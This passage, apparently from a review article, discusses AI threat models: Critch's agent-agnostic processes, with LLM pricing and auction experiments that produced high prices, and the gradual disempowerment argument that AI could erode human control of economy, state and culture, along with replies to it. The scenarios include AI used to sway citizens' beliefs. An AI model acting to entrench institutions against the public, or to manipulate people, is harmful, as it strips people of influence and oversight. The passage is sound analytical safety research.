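The restaurant example is weaker than it looks, because every walker wants to eat there. The companies are a better example of a result that nobody wants, but they are fictional. The experiments give mixed support to the general idea. High prices appeared with Q-learning, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so that outcome did not depend on one kind of agent. But in Struski and colleagues' auction, replacing GPT-5.4 with its smaller version raised efficiency in the last round from 67 to 91 percent under the same rules. Researchers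 therefore have to test whether each process is agent-agnostic by changing the agents and seeing whether the result changes.

Another objection to Critch's scenarios is that automated companies could still serve people. A company whose AI faithfully followed its shareholders' wishes could compete just as hard, and its shareholders would not want to run out of drinking water. This objection is good when the owners are harmed by what their own company does, but weaker when each company gains from using a shared resource and everyone bears the loss. Each group of shareholders might then want its own company to continue unless all had to stop.

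### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The longer version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), compares this with a scenario from Critch and Stuart Russell, in which institutions hand over control because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another.

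Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when workers strike or emigrate. If taxes on AI profits replaced that revenue, they argue, the government would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. It could also use AI to influence citizens' beliefs, making it harder for them to organize. Economic power would affect politics and culture, and these changes could reinforce one another until people's loss of influence was irreversible.

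Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because systems that obey their developers can still make institutions less dependent on the public. A company's AI can do this while faithfully raising profits, and a ministry's can do it while faithfully cutting costs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI might be more competent and less selfish than the people who now make those decisions. People could also ask the AI to predict where a policy would lead, and change course in time. This argument depends on whom the AI serves, since honest advice might help voters keep power but might also help a government manage without them.

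The essay also argues for postponing work on the problem. It says a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence would be easier to understand once it had begun, and powerful AI could help people deal with it. This is reasonable if people can still act when the problem becomes clear. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because the process would meanwhile weaken their means of acting, such as strikes and elections.

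There is little direct evidence on either side. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for leaving gaps in their mechanisms and for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. The two might not go together, because building advanced AI requires chip factories, power grids and stable trade. If the loss of human power badly damaged the institutions that keep these running, it could also slow the AI progress that was causing it.
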